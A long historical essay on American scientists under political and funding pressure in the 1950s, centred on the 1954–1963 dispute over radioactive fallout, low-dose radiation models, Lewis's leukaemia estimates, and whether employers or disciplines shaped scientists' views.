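Less famous scientists had been losing clearances for years. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate thesis on the atomic scientists' movement, Drueding (2004) dates the trouble to 1947 for people who had campaigned for civilian and international control of atomic energy. The best-known case was Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, whom congressional investigators accused of associating with spies. They never proved anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

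The movement had consisted mostly of young scientists, while Oppenheimer, Fermi, Conant and Lawrence, who already had influence in government, stayed out of it. Its leaders responded to the accusations by speaking more cautiously, and internal memos told members to separate political opinions from scientific facts. The movement had already dismissed an official, Daniel Melcher, in 1946, and FBI documents suggest it was trying to remove communist influence. Jessica Wang's history of the period describes scientists' organisations retreating from public campaigns and trying to help accused colleagues quietly. Kaiser found that investigators and the press were especially suspicious of theoretical physicists, whom they imagined carrying the secret of the bomb in their heads.

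Officials expected this to discourage dissent. In February 1950 Strauss told J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that the Fuchs case would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Yet that same month the twelve physicists issued their protest. The Federation of American Scientists, the movement's national body, warned that the Russians would build hydrogen bombs if America did. Bethe, the physicist Frederick Seitz and two colleagues also discussed the bomb on national radio, and the *Bulletin* printed the broadcast as *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). At least some eminent physicists, then, were still speaking publicly. A historian would need junior physicists' letters, or a record of who refused to sign, to find out how many of them kept silent.

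### Money and clearance as separate causes

Most of these punishments had little to do with research money. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study after 1954. For a theorist such as Bethe, who needed little equipment, losing a clearance was probably a more serious threat than losing a grant. Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory, had more reason to worry about money.

Lawrence's case is one of the clearest signs of financial fear in this history. Prosecutors expected him to testify against Oppenheimer, but he fell ill and did not appear. Galison and Bernstein think he also feared offending Oppenheimer's friends and endangering his laboratory's AEC funding. The fear about funding seems odd, since Strauss, Oppenheimer's chief opponent, ran the AEC, but Lawrence may have been thinking of Rabi, who chaired its advisory committee and testified for Oppenheimer. If so,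 concern about funding helped keep a supporter of the hydrogen bomb from testifying against one of its critics.

The AEC controlled both grants and clearances, so a physicist who kept quiet could have been afraid of losing either. Comparing people who had only one of the two would help separate these motives. A researcher with Navy money and no clearance had only a grant to lose. Rowe, an executive at the United Fruit Company, had a clearance but no physics department to support, and he signed the same statement as the university scientists. One case is weak evidence, but his signature suggests that academics' research money did not decide the committee's vote.

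Even for the leading figures, much of the evidence comes from people defending themselves or their friends. In 1952 Bethe wrote a secret history of the project to rebut complaints of delay. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he argued that Los Alamos had been right to plan the first test for November 1952, because the date Teller wanted, four to six months earlier, was impossible. He also gave Teller more credit for the new design than Teller claimed, calling it an unpredictable inspiration that more staff could not have produced sooner. Teller insisted that the design had grown naturally out of earlier work, which implied that a larger staff could have reached it faster. Each man's account supported his side of the argument over Oppenheimer.

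## The dispute over radioactive fallout, 1954 to 1963

The success of the hydrogen bomb settled whether physicists could build one, but testing it spread radioactive material over people thousands of miles away, and scientists disagreed about how many of those people it would harm. That question had a numerical answer, at least in principle, so scientists' judgments about fallout are easier to compare than their judgments about the bomb itself.

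In the Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a 15-megaton device in the Marshall Islands. Fazzi (2024) recounts in *Better Dead than Red, or Not?* that the radiation forced the evacuation of 236 islanders. Within a day, fallout also reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. Its chief radioman died a few months later of complications from radiation sickness. By June, AEC chairman Strauss had assured the public that radiation from testing was "far below the levels which could be harmful" to anyone.

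The 1946 law that created the AEC put weapons first, as Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom*. The agency's reassurances about fallout also followed an older pattern. In 1946 Shields Warren, a pathologist who later led the AEC's biology and medicine division, said that the atomic bombs had left "no residual effect of any significance" on their survivors (quoted in Fazzi). A year later the AEC's medical reviewers called the need for research on radioactive substances "urgent and extensive".

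### What fallout is

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into lighter elements, many of them radioactive, and carries them into the air. The particles that later come down are fallout. According to Caron's *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (2003), fallout from the first atomic bombs landed mainly nearby. Hydrogen bombs produced far more and threw it much higher. Material in the lower atmosphere came down over a wide area within months, while material in the stratosphere could fall around the world for years.

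Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil and plants into milk, and from milk into growing bones. Its radioactivity takes 29 years to fall by half, so it can irradiate the bone and the nearby marrow, which makes blood cells, for decades. Scientists therefore feared that it would cause bone cancer and leukaemia. Iodine-131 also reaches people through milk, but it collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so most of the danger comes soon after a test.

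Radiation can also damage the cells that become eggs and sperm. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller found that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose. Genetic harm appears in later generations, whereas cancer develops in the people exposed. Before 1957 the public argument was mostly about genetic harm.

### Two models of a small dose

The dispute was about the danger of small doses of radiation, since everyone accepted that large doses were dangerous. Scientists measured doses in roentgens, rads or rems, units that are nearly equal for most of the radiation in fallout.

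On the threshold model, the body can repair a small amount of damage, so a dose below some level does no lasting harm. Toxicologists were used to this pattern. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the example of sleeping pills, which do little damage at one a night but can kill if a month's supply is taken at once. On the linear no-threshold model, harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so many small doses do as much harm as one large dose of the same total size.

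The choice between the models matters most when many people each receive a very small dose. Suppose a million people receive 1 rad each, or 100 million people receive 0.01 rad each. The linear model predicts that radiation will cause the same number of cancers in both groups. If there is a threshold at 0.5 rad, the second group gets none. Fallout exposed many people to small doses, like those in the second group, so a scientist could accept all the evidence about high doses and still believe that the tests were harmless.

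Even a threshold would not necessarily have made fallout safe. Everyone already receives natural radiation from rocks and cosmic rays, and most people receive medical X-rays. George Beadle, who chaired the biology division at Caltech, estimated in 1957 that fallout came to perhaps a tenth of the natural level. He thought there might be little to worry about if the threshold was higher than the combined dose from all sources. Pauling pointed out that if it was lower, fallout would push some people over it.

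### From mutations to leukaemia

In June 1954 Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at Caltech, answered Strauss in a presidential address to a scientific society. He said that radiation causes mutations in proportion to the dose, almost certainly with no threshold, and that successive exposures add up. Nearly all the mutations are harmful, and the descendants who inherit them do not recover. He refused to calculate the number of human victims because nobody could reliably extrapolate from flies. He did not ask the government to stop testing, and said the gains might be worth the risk, but he wanted officials to admit that there was a risk.

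In a 1956 report on radiation, the National Academy of Sciences expected the average American to receive about a tenth of a roentgen from fallout over 30 years if testing continued at the same rate. Six of its geneticists put the rate of new mutations at about 0.5 per cent per roentgen. With roughly four million births a year, that meant about 2,000 harmful mutations a year in the United States. The natural number was at least 100 times larger. The report was generally reassuring about tests and contained little about cancer.

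Edward Lewis, another Caltech geneticist, filled this gap. When he began in 1955, he doubted that leukaemia risk would rise in simple proportion to dose, as Muller had found for mutations. He assumed that it did only "for discussion purposes", and his first rough estimate of the risk was at least ten times higher than the one he eventually published. Caron, who interviewed him and plainly admires him, says that he was curious whether mutations in body cells could cause cancer and was not campaigning against tests. Her account is supported by the fact that he changed his mind about the proportional relationship.

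Lewis's paper appeared in *Science* on 17 May 1957. He had collected data on four groups: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, adults who had received X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants treated for an enlarged thymus, and American radiologists. Other researchers had already reported how leukaemia among the survivors varied with distance from the explosion, and Lewis added estimates of the dose at each distance. To see how to calculate a rate from such data, suppose 10,000 people receive 100 rads each and 20 more of them than expected develop leukaemia in ten years. Dividing 20 by 10,000 people, 100 rads and 10 years gives 2 cases per million people per rad per year.

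That was Lewis's actual estimate. Mazumdar and Nagaratnam had independently published a figure of 3 per million in March. Lewis thought it significant that the radiologists, who had received perhaps 0.1 rad a day or less over many years, had about the same rate per rad as the survivors, who had received theirs all at once. If the body could repair the damage from small doses, the radiologists should have had a lower rate. But nobody had measured the radiologists' doses properly, and even 0.1 rad a day was far more than anyone was getting from worldwide fallout.

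Lewis also estimated that if every American's bones contained as much strontium-90 as the official limit for the public allowed, there would be an extra 500 to 1,000 cases of leukaemia a year, an increase of 5 to 10 per cent. American children then had only about a hundredth of that amount in their bones, so this was a criticism of the limit rather than a forecast.

### Thirty-four cases

Suppose that fallout gives each of 170 million Americans 0.1 rad, roughly what the National Academy expected from 30 years of testing. On Lewis's coefficient, the number of extra leukaemia cases a year is:

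2 per million × 0.1 × 170 million = 34

Each person's added chance of leukaemia from the tests would be 1 in 5 million a year. That meant 34 more cases a year in a country that already had about 11,400, an increase of 0.3 per cent. By the same reasoning, medical X-rays caused about 1,200 cases a year. An opponent of testing could correctly say that the tests would give 34 people a year a disease that was then almost always fatal, and a supporter could also correctly say that nobody's own risk had noticeably changed.

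National statistics also could not reveal the 34 extra victims or rule them out. If the average is 11,400 cases a year, chance alone typically moves the annual count up or down by about 100.

Some people received much more than the average. The AEC considered 3.9 roentgens a year acceptable for people living near the Nevada test site. By Lewis's coefficient, a person who received that dose in a single year would have an added leukaemia risk of about 1 in 128,000 a year, 39 times the risk in the national example.

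### Libby's comparisons

Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, was the agency's chief scientific spokesman on fallout. On 24 April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, called on the nuclear powers to agree to stop testing. In his statement, which Oslo radio broadcast, he argued that testing was harming the whole world's health for the security of a few nations. Libby replied the next day in an open letter.

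Libby wrote that living a mile above sea level doubles a person's dose of cosmic rays, and that some brick houses expose their occupants to many times more radiation than fallout does. He knew of no epidemics of bone cancer or leukaemia in places like Denver. He conceded that "no scientist contends that there is no risk". But he thought the risk from tests was small and controlled, and that the risk of abandoning the country's defences was terrible.

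The comparisons gave readers a fair idea of the dose, but the absence of an epidemic in Denver proved very little. A city of half a million people would have had about 33 cases of leukaemia a year. If its altitude had given everyone an additional rad, there would have been one more case a year by Lewis's coefficient, which nobody would have noticed. The comparisons also ignored consent, since people could choose whether to live in Denver or in a brick house but not whether to be exposed to fallout. Harrison Brown, a Caltech geochemist, objected that Libby had decided the tests were necessary and then looked for proof that they were safe. Brown thought that, with so much at stake, those who wanted the tests should have to prove them safe.

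Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* reports that Libby had at some point gone much further, claiming that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. In 1957 Lewis took the average American's dose from fallout to be about 0.001 roentgen a year. At 15,000 times that dose, a single year's exposure would cause about 5,100 cases of leukaemia annually on the linear model. Libby's claim required a threshold dose below which radiation is harmless, so at that level the two men must have disagreed about the arithmetic as well as how to describe it.

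### The hearings of 1957

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held public hearings on fallout on 27–29 May and 3–7 June 1957. In a letter to Strauss, the committee named seven AEC officials and seven scientists from the AEC's laboratories whom it wanted as expert witnesses (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy 1957). It also asked for testimony that would let a reader tell results from conclusions. The hearing record ran to about 2,000 pages.

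Lewis testified on 3 June. He told the committee to expect about 10 deaths from leukaemia a year in the United States at the current rate of fallout, but only 1 to 3 at first, because the material had yet to accumulate. The dose he used, 0.001 roentgen a year, adds up to 0.03 over 30 years, and applying his coefficient to that total gives 10 deaths a year. He called this "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, but added that "it does correspond to somebody". He admitted that he had only one small set of data below 100 rems. Without better information, he thought it prudent to assume that the straight-line relation between dose and leukaemia continued at low doses.

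Warren, who by then advised the AEC, thought the low-dose numbers were too weak to support a firm conclusion. He wanted policy to follow the most probable case, which he believed was a threshold. Ernest Pollard, a biophysicist at Yale, replied that the two possible mistakes were not equally serious. If the government assumed no threshold and later found one, it would have lost little, but if it relied on a threshold that did not exist, "we are in trouble". Pollard's argument holds even if a threshold is more likely than not, provided that unnecessary caution does little harm. Libby and others thought giving up tests would do great harm, so the disagreement about biology was also a disagreement about the Soviet Union.

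Senator Anderson pressed Warren on his standards of evidence. One of Anderson's colleagues had called Lewis's assumption an educated guess, and Anderson asked whether the official safe level of strontium-90 was also an educated guess. Warren first said no, then agreed that it was.

The committee's summary called the existence of a threshold for nongenetic effects "the great unknown". It also dropped "sunshine unit", the AEC's name for its measure of strontium-90 in bone, because the name seemed intended to mislead.

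That October the AEC's advisory committee on biology and medicine took a position between the two sides. According to a newspaper report, *Atom Tests "Should Be Kept To Minimum"*, the committee said the harm from fallout was "well within tolerable limits". But because the tests were causing a bad reaction, it recommended holding no more of them than science and the military required.

### Pauling against Teller

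Two days before Lewis's paper came out, Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to end nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, and it eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures from 49 countries. The petition stated flatly that "Each added amount of radiation causes damage". Many geneticists believed this was true of mutations, but it was an assumption for cancer.

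Pauling usually multiplied small risks by large populations. In his book *No More War!* he applied Lewis's coefficient to the world's population and concluded that each year of testing would cause 8,000 deaths from leukaemia. Lewis thought this figure was too high because Pauling had treated everyone on Earth as equally exposed, whereas witnesses at the hearings had said that most fallout would stay in the northern hemisphere.

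The weapons physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter answered the petition in *Life* magazine. They argued that natural radiation and medical X-rays were more dangerous than the tests, and that the chance of getting leukaemia or bone cancer from fallout was negligible. On 20 February 1958 Pauling and Teller debated for an hour on KQED, a San Francisco television station.

Pauling read out passages from the *Life* article that he called untrue or seriously misleading. According to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology, he then estimated that continued testing would cause disease-producing mutations in 15,000 children a year. Teller replied that nobody had proved the alleged cancers "by any kind of decent and clear statistics". He said there might be damage or none, and that very small amounts of radioactivity might even be helpful. He suggested that men's clothes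 could also cause sperm mutations.

Teller was right that no statistics had shown leukaemia from fallout, but the effect Lewis predicted was too small for statistics to detect. Teller's demand for statistical evidence would have let any small, widespread risk pass as unproven. Pauling gave viewers a number that depended on extrapolation from animals to people, and gave them little idea of how uncertain it was.

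Pauling and Teller agreed more about weapons than their reputations suggest. Pauling said that the great stockpiles were deterrents that would prevent war. He wanted to stop tests partly because he feared that many more countries would acquire bombs. Teller, who had left Europe to escape the Nazis, thought that peace with the Soviet Union had to rest on force for the time being, and that freedom was worth a war. According to the archive's description of KQED's *The Great Opposites; Fallout and Disarmament* (1958), he also believed that the United States could fight and win a limited nuclear war. The two men would still have disagreed about tests even if they had agreed on the number of leukaemia cases.

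Beadle wrote in 1957 that people who thought bombs prevented war tended to argue that the biological hazards were too small to matter. Those who thought bombs made war more likely, he added, felt an almost irresistible urge to support their position with arguments that sounded scientific but were not. Whether scientists' employers and funders also influenced their views is a separate question.

### What nobody knew

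The main uncertainty was the effect of low doses. A later review by Sutow and Conard found that leukaemia among the Japanese survivors rose in a straight line with dose between 100 and 900 rads. A dose of 0.1 rad is a thousandth of the lowest dose in that range. The review also quoted a warning that the arthritis patients provided no evidence about doses below 500 rads.

Two critics from AEC laboratories published objections to Lewis in 1958. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge, pointed out that Lewis had used the same dose estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the two bombs gave off different radiation and the cities had different terrain. He also found that Lewis had labelled 90 per cent margins as 95 per cent. Kimball concluded that the data could not show the shape of the curve, and said that anyone who used them to establish a threshold would face similar criticism.

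Austin Brues of Argonne went further and argued that a straight line was improbable. Lewis had assigned one group of survivors an average dose of 50 rems. Brues's best point was that those in the group who developed leukaemia had also suffered acute radiation sickness, so they had probably received at least 100 rems. This removed much of Lewis's evidence about low doses, but it provided no evidence for a threshold.

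The low-dose numbers could settle little, as another count of the survivors shows. There were three cases of leukaemia among 32,692 people who had received about 2 rems, and nine among 32,963 who had received almost nothing. Lewis's coefficient predicts only one extra case in the first group every seven or eight years. With so few cases, chance can easily produce a larger difference in either direction, so these counts are weak evidence that small doses protect people.

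Experiments on mice gave no clear answer either. Miriam Finkel, also at Argonne, concluded in 1958 that strontium-90 probably had a threshold, which for people would be between 5 and 15 microcuries, according to *The effects of strontium-90 on mice* (1959). If she was right, the limit of 0.1 microcuries for the general public was very safe. But applying her result to people required the kind of extrapolation for which critics had attacked the geneticists.

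The strongest hint of harm at low doses came from Britain, where Alice Stewart's team interviewed mothers and found that children were twice as likely to develop leukaemia if their mothers had received pelvic X-rays during pregnancy. But mothers of sick children may have remembered their X-rays better, and a fetus may be unusually sensitive to radiation.

Scientists were also unsure how much radiation people were receiving. Lewis complained in 1955 that the AEC's published measurements left out the periods of testing and gave details only for the northeastern United States. Nobody knew how long the added risk of leukaemia lasted, or whether strontium-90 in bone could cause the disease.

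Later evidence has supported each side on some points. Doctors who followed the survivors for decades found that radiation had also caused many other cancers, so Lewis's count of leukaemia alone understated the total harm. For leukaemia, a small dose seems to do less damage per rad than a large one. The survivors' children have not shown a clear increase in inherited disease, which Muller and Sturtevant had feared most. *Radiation and Risk* (1995), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, said that there was still no convincing evidence that natural background radiation was harmful. But any harm from such doses would be very hard to detect, so the lack of evidence does not establish a threshold.

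### The treaty of 1963

Eisenhower announced a moratorium on nuclear tests beginning in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground, where rock would contain most of the radioactive material.

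The treaty ended the public dispute without settling whether 0.1 rad was harmful. France and China did not sign, and both later tested bombs in the air, but fallout declined and most people lost interest in the question. Opponents of fallout had won most of what they had asked for on health grounds. But the weapons laboratories could still develop new bombs, and the treaty did not become the first step towards disarmament that Pauling had hoped for.

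## Did employers and funders predict scientists' views of fallout?

The officials who called fallout harmless worked for the AEC, whose scientists also tended to play down the hazard. Most of their best-known critics worked at universities. In a 1979 article on the origins of the debate, Carolyn Kopp linked scientists' positions to this difference in affiliation.

If employers influenced scientists' judgments, that would explain this pattern. But the pattern could also have arisen because the AEC hired from fields whose scientists already expected small doses to be harmless, or because people who thought the tests were necessary were more willing to work for the AEC.

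### Ten participants

The table lists ten prominent participants and their positions around 1957. They are examples, not a representative sample, because scientists usually became prominent in this dispute by taking a side.

| Name | Field | Employer | Tie to the AEC | View of small doses or of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willard Libby | Chemistry | AEC | Commissioner | Some risk, but small and worth taking |
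| Shields Warren | Medicine | Boston hospital | Former division head, then adviser | A threshold is most likely |
| Austin Brues | Medicine | Argonne National Laboratory | Worked in an AEC laboratory | A straight line is improbable |
| Edward Teller | Physics | University of California | Worked on weapons at Livermore, an AEC laboratory | Harm is unproven and at most negligible |
| James Neel | Medicine and genetics | University of Michigan | AEC money for studies of bomb survivors | No threshold, but low-dose harm is too small to detect |
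| Curt Stern | Genetics | University of California | Fruit fly research for the wartime Manhattan Project | No dose is safe |
| Edward Lewis | Genetics | Caltech | Experiments at Argonne, but no clearance | No evidence of a threshold, so assume none |
| Hermann Muller | Genetics | Indiana University | Kept off its 1955 delegation | Mutations rise in proportion to dose |
| Linus Pauling | Chemistry | Caltech | None known | All added radiation does damage, so stop the tests |
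| Harrison Brown | Geochemistry | Caltech | Wartime plutonium project | Supporters of tests should prove them safe |

Libby, Warren, Brues and Teller all had an AEC post or worked in one of its laboratories, and all four were more reassuring than the five university scientists at the bottom of the table. Neel, who had AEC money but a university job, came in between. Employment therefore predicts these ten views well, but scientific field predicts most of them too. None of the pure geneticists worked for the AEC, while both pure physicians did or had in the past.

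The chemists are a more useful comparison because they had broadly similar training but different employers. Libby defended the tests, and Pauling and Brown criticised them, as the affiliation explanation predicts. However, the three men also disagreed about whether the tests made the country safer. Libby presumably would not have accepted a seat on the AEC if he had shared Pauling's opinion of its weapons.

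### Geneticists and physicians

Jolly's dissertation on the fallout controversy, *Thresholds of uncertainty* (2004), found that views differed by field. Before the war, geneticists had learned from their experiments that any dose of radiation causes a proportional amount of genetic injury. Physicians and medical researchers generally expected radiation to injure the exposed person only above a threshold dose.

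The two groups also disagreed about how a responsible scientist should behave while the question was open. Most geneticists thought they had a duty to warn the public, because they believed every increase in exposure did harm. Most physicians thought it irresponsible to discuss dangers that were possible but improbable, because this might create an irrational fear of radiation.

A disagreement between fields can easily look like the influence of an employer. Imagine that 20 AEC scientists and 20 university scientists testify about fallout. The AEC's witnesses are 16 physicians and 4 geneticists, and the universities' are 4 physicians and 16 geneticists. Suppose that three-quarters of physicians and one-quarter of geneticists believe in a threshold, whoever employs them. Then 13 of the AEC's witnesses (12 physicians and 1 geneticist) will believe in one, compared with 7 of the universities'.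 The AEC's scientists would be almost twice as likely to believe in a threshold, even though their employer had not changed anyone's mind.

Employers and funders probably did predict scientists' views of fallout to some extent, though nobody has published the actual numbers. Warren, a pathologist, had run the AEC's biology and medicine division. *Radiation cancer and mutation in the atomic age* describes radiation guidelines of the period as focused on harm to the exposed person, which was the physicians' subject. An agency that took most of its health advice from doctors would have heard a lot about thresholds even if it had no weapons to test.

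Physicians outside the AEC also had a reason to prefer a threshold model. On the linear model, medical X-rays caused far more leukaemia than the tests did, so a radiologist who accepted it had to accept that his own practice harmed some patients. Even if scientists' views of fallout followed their discipline, motivated reasoning could therefore still have shaped them, because members of a discipline can share an interest.

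Geneticists also did not reach their opinions independently. Caron describes Muller writing to dozens of colleagues from Indiana to encourage them to speak out. Many of them had connections to Muller's teacher, Thomas Hunt Morgan, who had founded Caltech's biology division. Sturtevant was another of Morgan's students. Lewis remembered that he began studying leukaemia after a lunch at Caltech's faculty club, where he found that some colleagues did not know low doses might cause cancer. Three of the five critics in the table worked at Caltech, so some of the apparent effect of field may be due to a small circle of friends.

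Scientific discipline doesn't explain everything the AEC said, either. In the 1950s geneticists disagreed about how much hidden variation a healthy population contains. Muller's side thought nearly all mutations were harmful, while Theodosius Dobzhansky's side thought genetic variety was often useful. According to *Atomic testing and population genetics* (1993), AEC officials misrepresented both sides when they claimed that small doses of radiation did no significant genetic harm and might do some good.

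Muller and Dobzhansky both served on the National Academy of Sciences panel that reported on genetic damage in 1956. *Of Epistemes and Insects* recounts that the panel's main dispute was over whether to estimate total harm as a loss of Darwinian fitness, or success in leaving descendants. Many members thought fitness was a misleading measure of human welfare. Muller saw the difficulty but knew no other way to add up damage across all genes and into the distant future. Both men signed a compromise, which the AEC's officials could have repeated if they had simply been repeating the geneticists they consulted.

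### Geneticists who took the AEC's money

Several geneticists relied on the AEC and still produced evidence that radiation was dangerous. Stern and his colleague Warren Spencer did their fruit fly experiments for the Manhattan Project and concluded that no dose of radiation was low enough to be harmless. At the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, William Russell exposed mice to X-rays and reported in 1951 that they were considerably more prone to mutations than flies, which strengthened the geneticists' case that radiation endangered people.

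Neel, Stern's first doctoral student and later a physician, is harder to classify. The AEC paid for his long study of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. According to *James V. Neel and Yuri E. Dubrova* (Goldstein and Stawkowski, 2014), he accepted that harm was proportional to dose but thought the chance of injury from a low dose was too small to matter statistically. In 1966 he and his colleagues reported no demonstrable effect of the parents' exposure on their children's death rates. They warned that this was not evidence that the bombs had done no genetic damage, and said mutations must have occurred unless humans differed from every other species studied.

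A sponsor could use Neel's results to reassure the public, but someone trying to please the AEC would probably not have given his warning. His background in both genetics and medicine explains his position at least as well as his funding does. He assumed, as a geneticist would, that there was no threshold, and he judged how large the danger was from human patients rather than flies.

Lewis and Beadle also depended on the AEC for access to radiation sources. In the early 1950s Lewis was testing whether chromosome changes in fruit flies could measure an unknown dose of radiation. He exposed some flies to the reactor at Argonne and wanted to take others to a nuclear test, but the government refused him clearance. He believed this was because he had visited a fellow academic to play chess, and the man turned out to be leading a Communist group. Beadle took the flies instead and received a significant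 dose himself. In July 1955 Beadle, evidently not reassured by his access to the test site, circulated a memo at Caltech asking whether there was any reason to believe that low doses did not cause leukaemia.

Their dependence may have affected their tone more than their conclusions. When Lewis criticised the AEC's published fallout measurements that November, Beadle suggested sending Lewis's memo to two AEC officials. Lewis thought of adding a "covering and softening letter". This could have been self-censorship or ordinary tact, since the AEC had promised more data and pointed out that nobody had specifically asked for any.

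An AEC grant, or the use of an AEC reactor, was a poor predictor of what a geneticist would say about radiation. A university scientist with an AEC grant still worked for the university and had colleagues who might admire him for speaking out. Dissenting from inside the agency may have been harder.

### Dissent inside the AEC

In the early 1960s Harold Knapp, a mathematician in the AEC's fallout studies branch, tried to estimate how much iodine-131 had reached children near the Nevada test site. The AEC had focused on radiation from outside the body and had not measured iodine in local milk during the heavy fallout of May 1953, so Knapp had to reconstruct the dose from other measurements. He estimated that infants in St George, Utah, who drank fresh local milk could have received 120 to 440 rads to the thyroid from a single test. This was roughly 30 to 110 times the AEC's yearly limit of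 3.9 roentgens for people near the site, although Knapp's figure applied to only one organ.

Some of Knapp's superiors resisted publication of his study, but the AEC released it in 1963. Knapp is a strong counterexample to the idea that working for the AEC determined what scientists believed, because he reached an alarming conclusion while employed there. The resistance he met also shows that the public could not learn what the agency's staff believed from its official statements.

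Knapp's case also weakens the argument that insiders were calmer because they knew more. He had better access to the AEC's records than Pauling or Lewis did, and the records made him more worried. The agency had been confident about iodine in milk partly because it lacked measurements.

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin are a later case. In 1963 the AEC set up a biomedical programme at its Livermore laboratory and put Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, in charge. In 1969 he and Tamplin argued that if the whole population received the average dose then permitted from nuclear activities, many thousands more people would eventually die of cancer each year. They wanted limits at least ten times stricter. Livermore became inhospitable to them, and both eventually left. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee published a lower estimate, which was still thousands of deaths a year.

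Gofman later regretted not having warned of the danger much earlier. Without his private papers from the 1950s, it is hard to know whether he had doubts then and kept them to himself. His case also comes from a different period. By 1969 the United States had stopped atmospheric testing, and the argument was largely about nuclear power, which was less closely tied to national defence.

Departures like these are a form of selection. A historian who counted opinions at Livermore in the late 1970s would have missed both men and could have overestimated how far the AEC had persuaded its employees.

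### Exclusion and pressure

The clearest reprisal against a geneticist was Muller's exclusion from the 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The AEC, which controlled the American delegation, rejected his paper and did not make him a delegate, so he could not join the discussion. Caron reports that the AEC called the paper inadmissible at a conference on peaceful uses because he had mentioned the bombing of Hiroshima.

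Muller attended anyway. He sat silently at the session on the genetic effects of radiation, and the audience gave him a standing ovation. Beadle responded with an editorial in *Science* calling for free discussion of radiation hazards, and Muller joined the Academy's panel on genetic damage. If the AEC meant to reduce his influence, it failed. But Muller was a Nobel laureate, and *Science* would not have run an editorial about a young geneticist who lost a chance to speak at Geneva.

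University leaders also put pressure on scientists. On 14 October 1956 the *Los Angeles Times* published a statement by ten Caltech physicists supporting the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, who had proposed that the United States stop testing for as long as other countries did the same. Several of those involved had helped build the atomic bomb, including Robert Christy, who had developed the trigger for the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The physicists mainly wanted to restart negotiations on international control, and listed less exposure to fallout as an additional benefit.

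The next day Caltech's president DuBridge and the chairman of its trustees published statements condemning them. Other trustees, including John McCone, who soon became chairman of the AEC, wrote to DuBridge to complain. DuBridge said that scientists were not especially competent to advise on diplomacy, and that his own government contacts had convinced him testing should continue until there were enforceable agreements. Yet the advice against the hydrogen bomb that he had signed in 1949 discussed strategy and morality at length. He may have thought that secret advice was proper but a public statement in an election campaign was not.

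No physicist seems to have lost his job over the statement. But a university president with strong AEC connections did rebuke his own professors, so an academic post did not put a scientist beyond the agency's influence.

Pauling came under pressure from both the government and Caltech. In 1952, before the dispute over fallout began, the State Department refused him a passport because of his politics. In 1958, with trustees unhappy about his campaign, he gave up the chairmanship of Caltech's chemistry division. In June 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned him and demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures for his petition. He refused because he thought those people would suffer for it. He left Caltech in 1963.

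None of this stopped Pauling, but the demand for names mainly threatened people less famous than he was. The 11,000 signatures show that many scientists were willing to support him publicly by early 1958. Nobody has counted how many became reluctant to sign later appeals.

### The charge that geneticists exaggerated

The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has in turn accused the critics of self-interest. In *The Genetics Panel of the NAS BEAR I Committee (1956)* (2014), he argued that some members of the Academy's panel had exaggerated the risks of radiation to promote their own science. He relied partly on letters that the historian Michael Seltzer had found.

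Adams (2014), in *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56*, quotes the most damaging exchange. In 1957 Milislav Demerec, a member of the panel, told Dobzhansky that he had trouble "keeping a straight face" when people talked about the tremendous dangers of radiation. Dobzhansky answered that they both cared about genetics research and were "willing to stretch a point when necessary". He added that the public scare was useful because it might get genetics money that the authorities would otherwise withhold.

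This is better evidence of motive than most historians have found for the AEC's scientists, who seldom wrote down that they were bending the truth for money. But it has limits, since both letters date from 1957, after the panel reported in June 1956, and Dobzhansky warned in the same letter against stretching the point too far. Demerec wrote that several prominent geneticists agreed with him, so the field was less united in private than it looked. This suggests that some geneticists censored themselves, making the field seem more alarmed than it was.

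The panel's report is also hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten the public about weapons tests, because it was generally reassuring about the tests. The newspapers stressed its more alarming claim that even the smallest dose did harm.

Adams, a nuclear engineer by experience and an advocate of nuclear power, suggests that the Rockefeller Foundation had reason to encourage fear of nuclear energy because its fortune came from oil. The foundation paid for the study, and Warren Weaver, who chaired the genetics panel, directed the foundation's natural sciences programme. At least four panel members had previously received its grants. But Adams cites no letter or instruction to that effect, and his own list of grant holders weakens his case because it includes Demerec, who privately laughed at the danger, as well as Muller and Sturtevant, who took it seriously.

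Calabrese wrote in a reply to one critic that the panel should be investigated for scientific misconduct. *More fraudulent history of cancer risk assessment*, which he later wrote with Selby, alleged that the panel had used falsified data. In a related letter, the two attacked Russell's mouse data, which came from an AEC laboratory. If they were right, an AEC employee had supplied figures that overstated the danger of radiation, the opposite of what one would expect from his affiliation.

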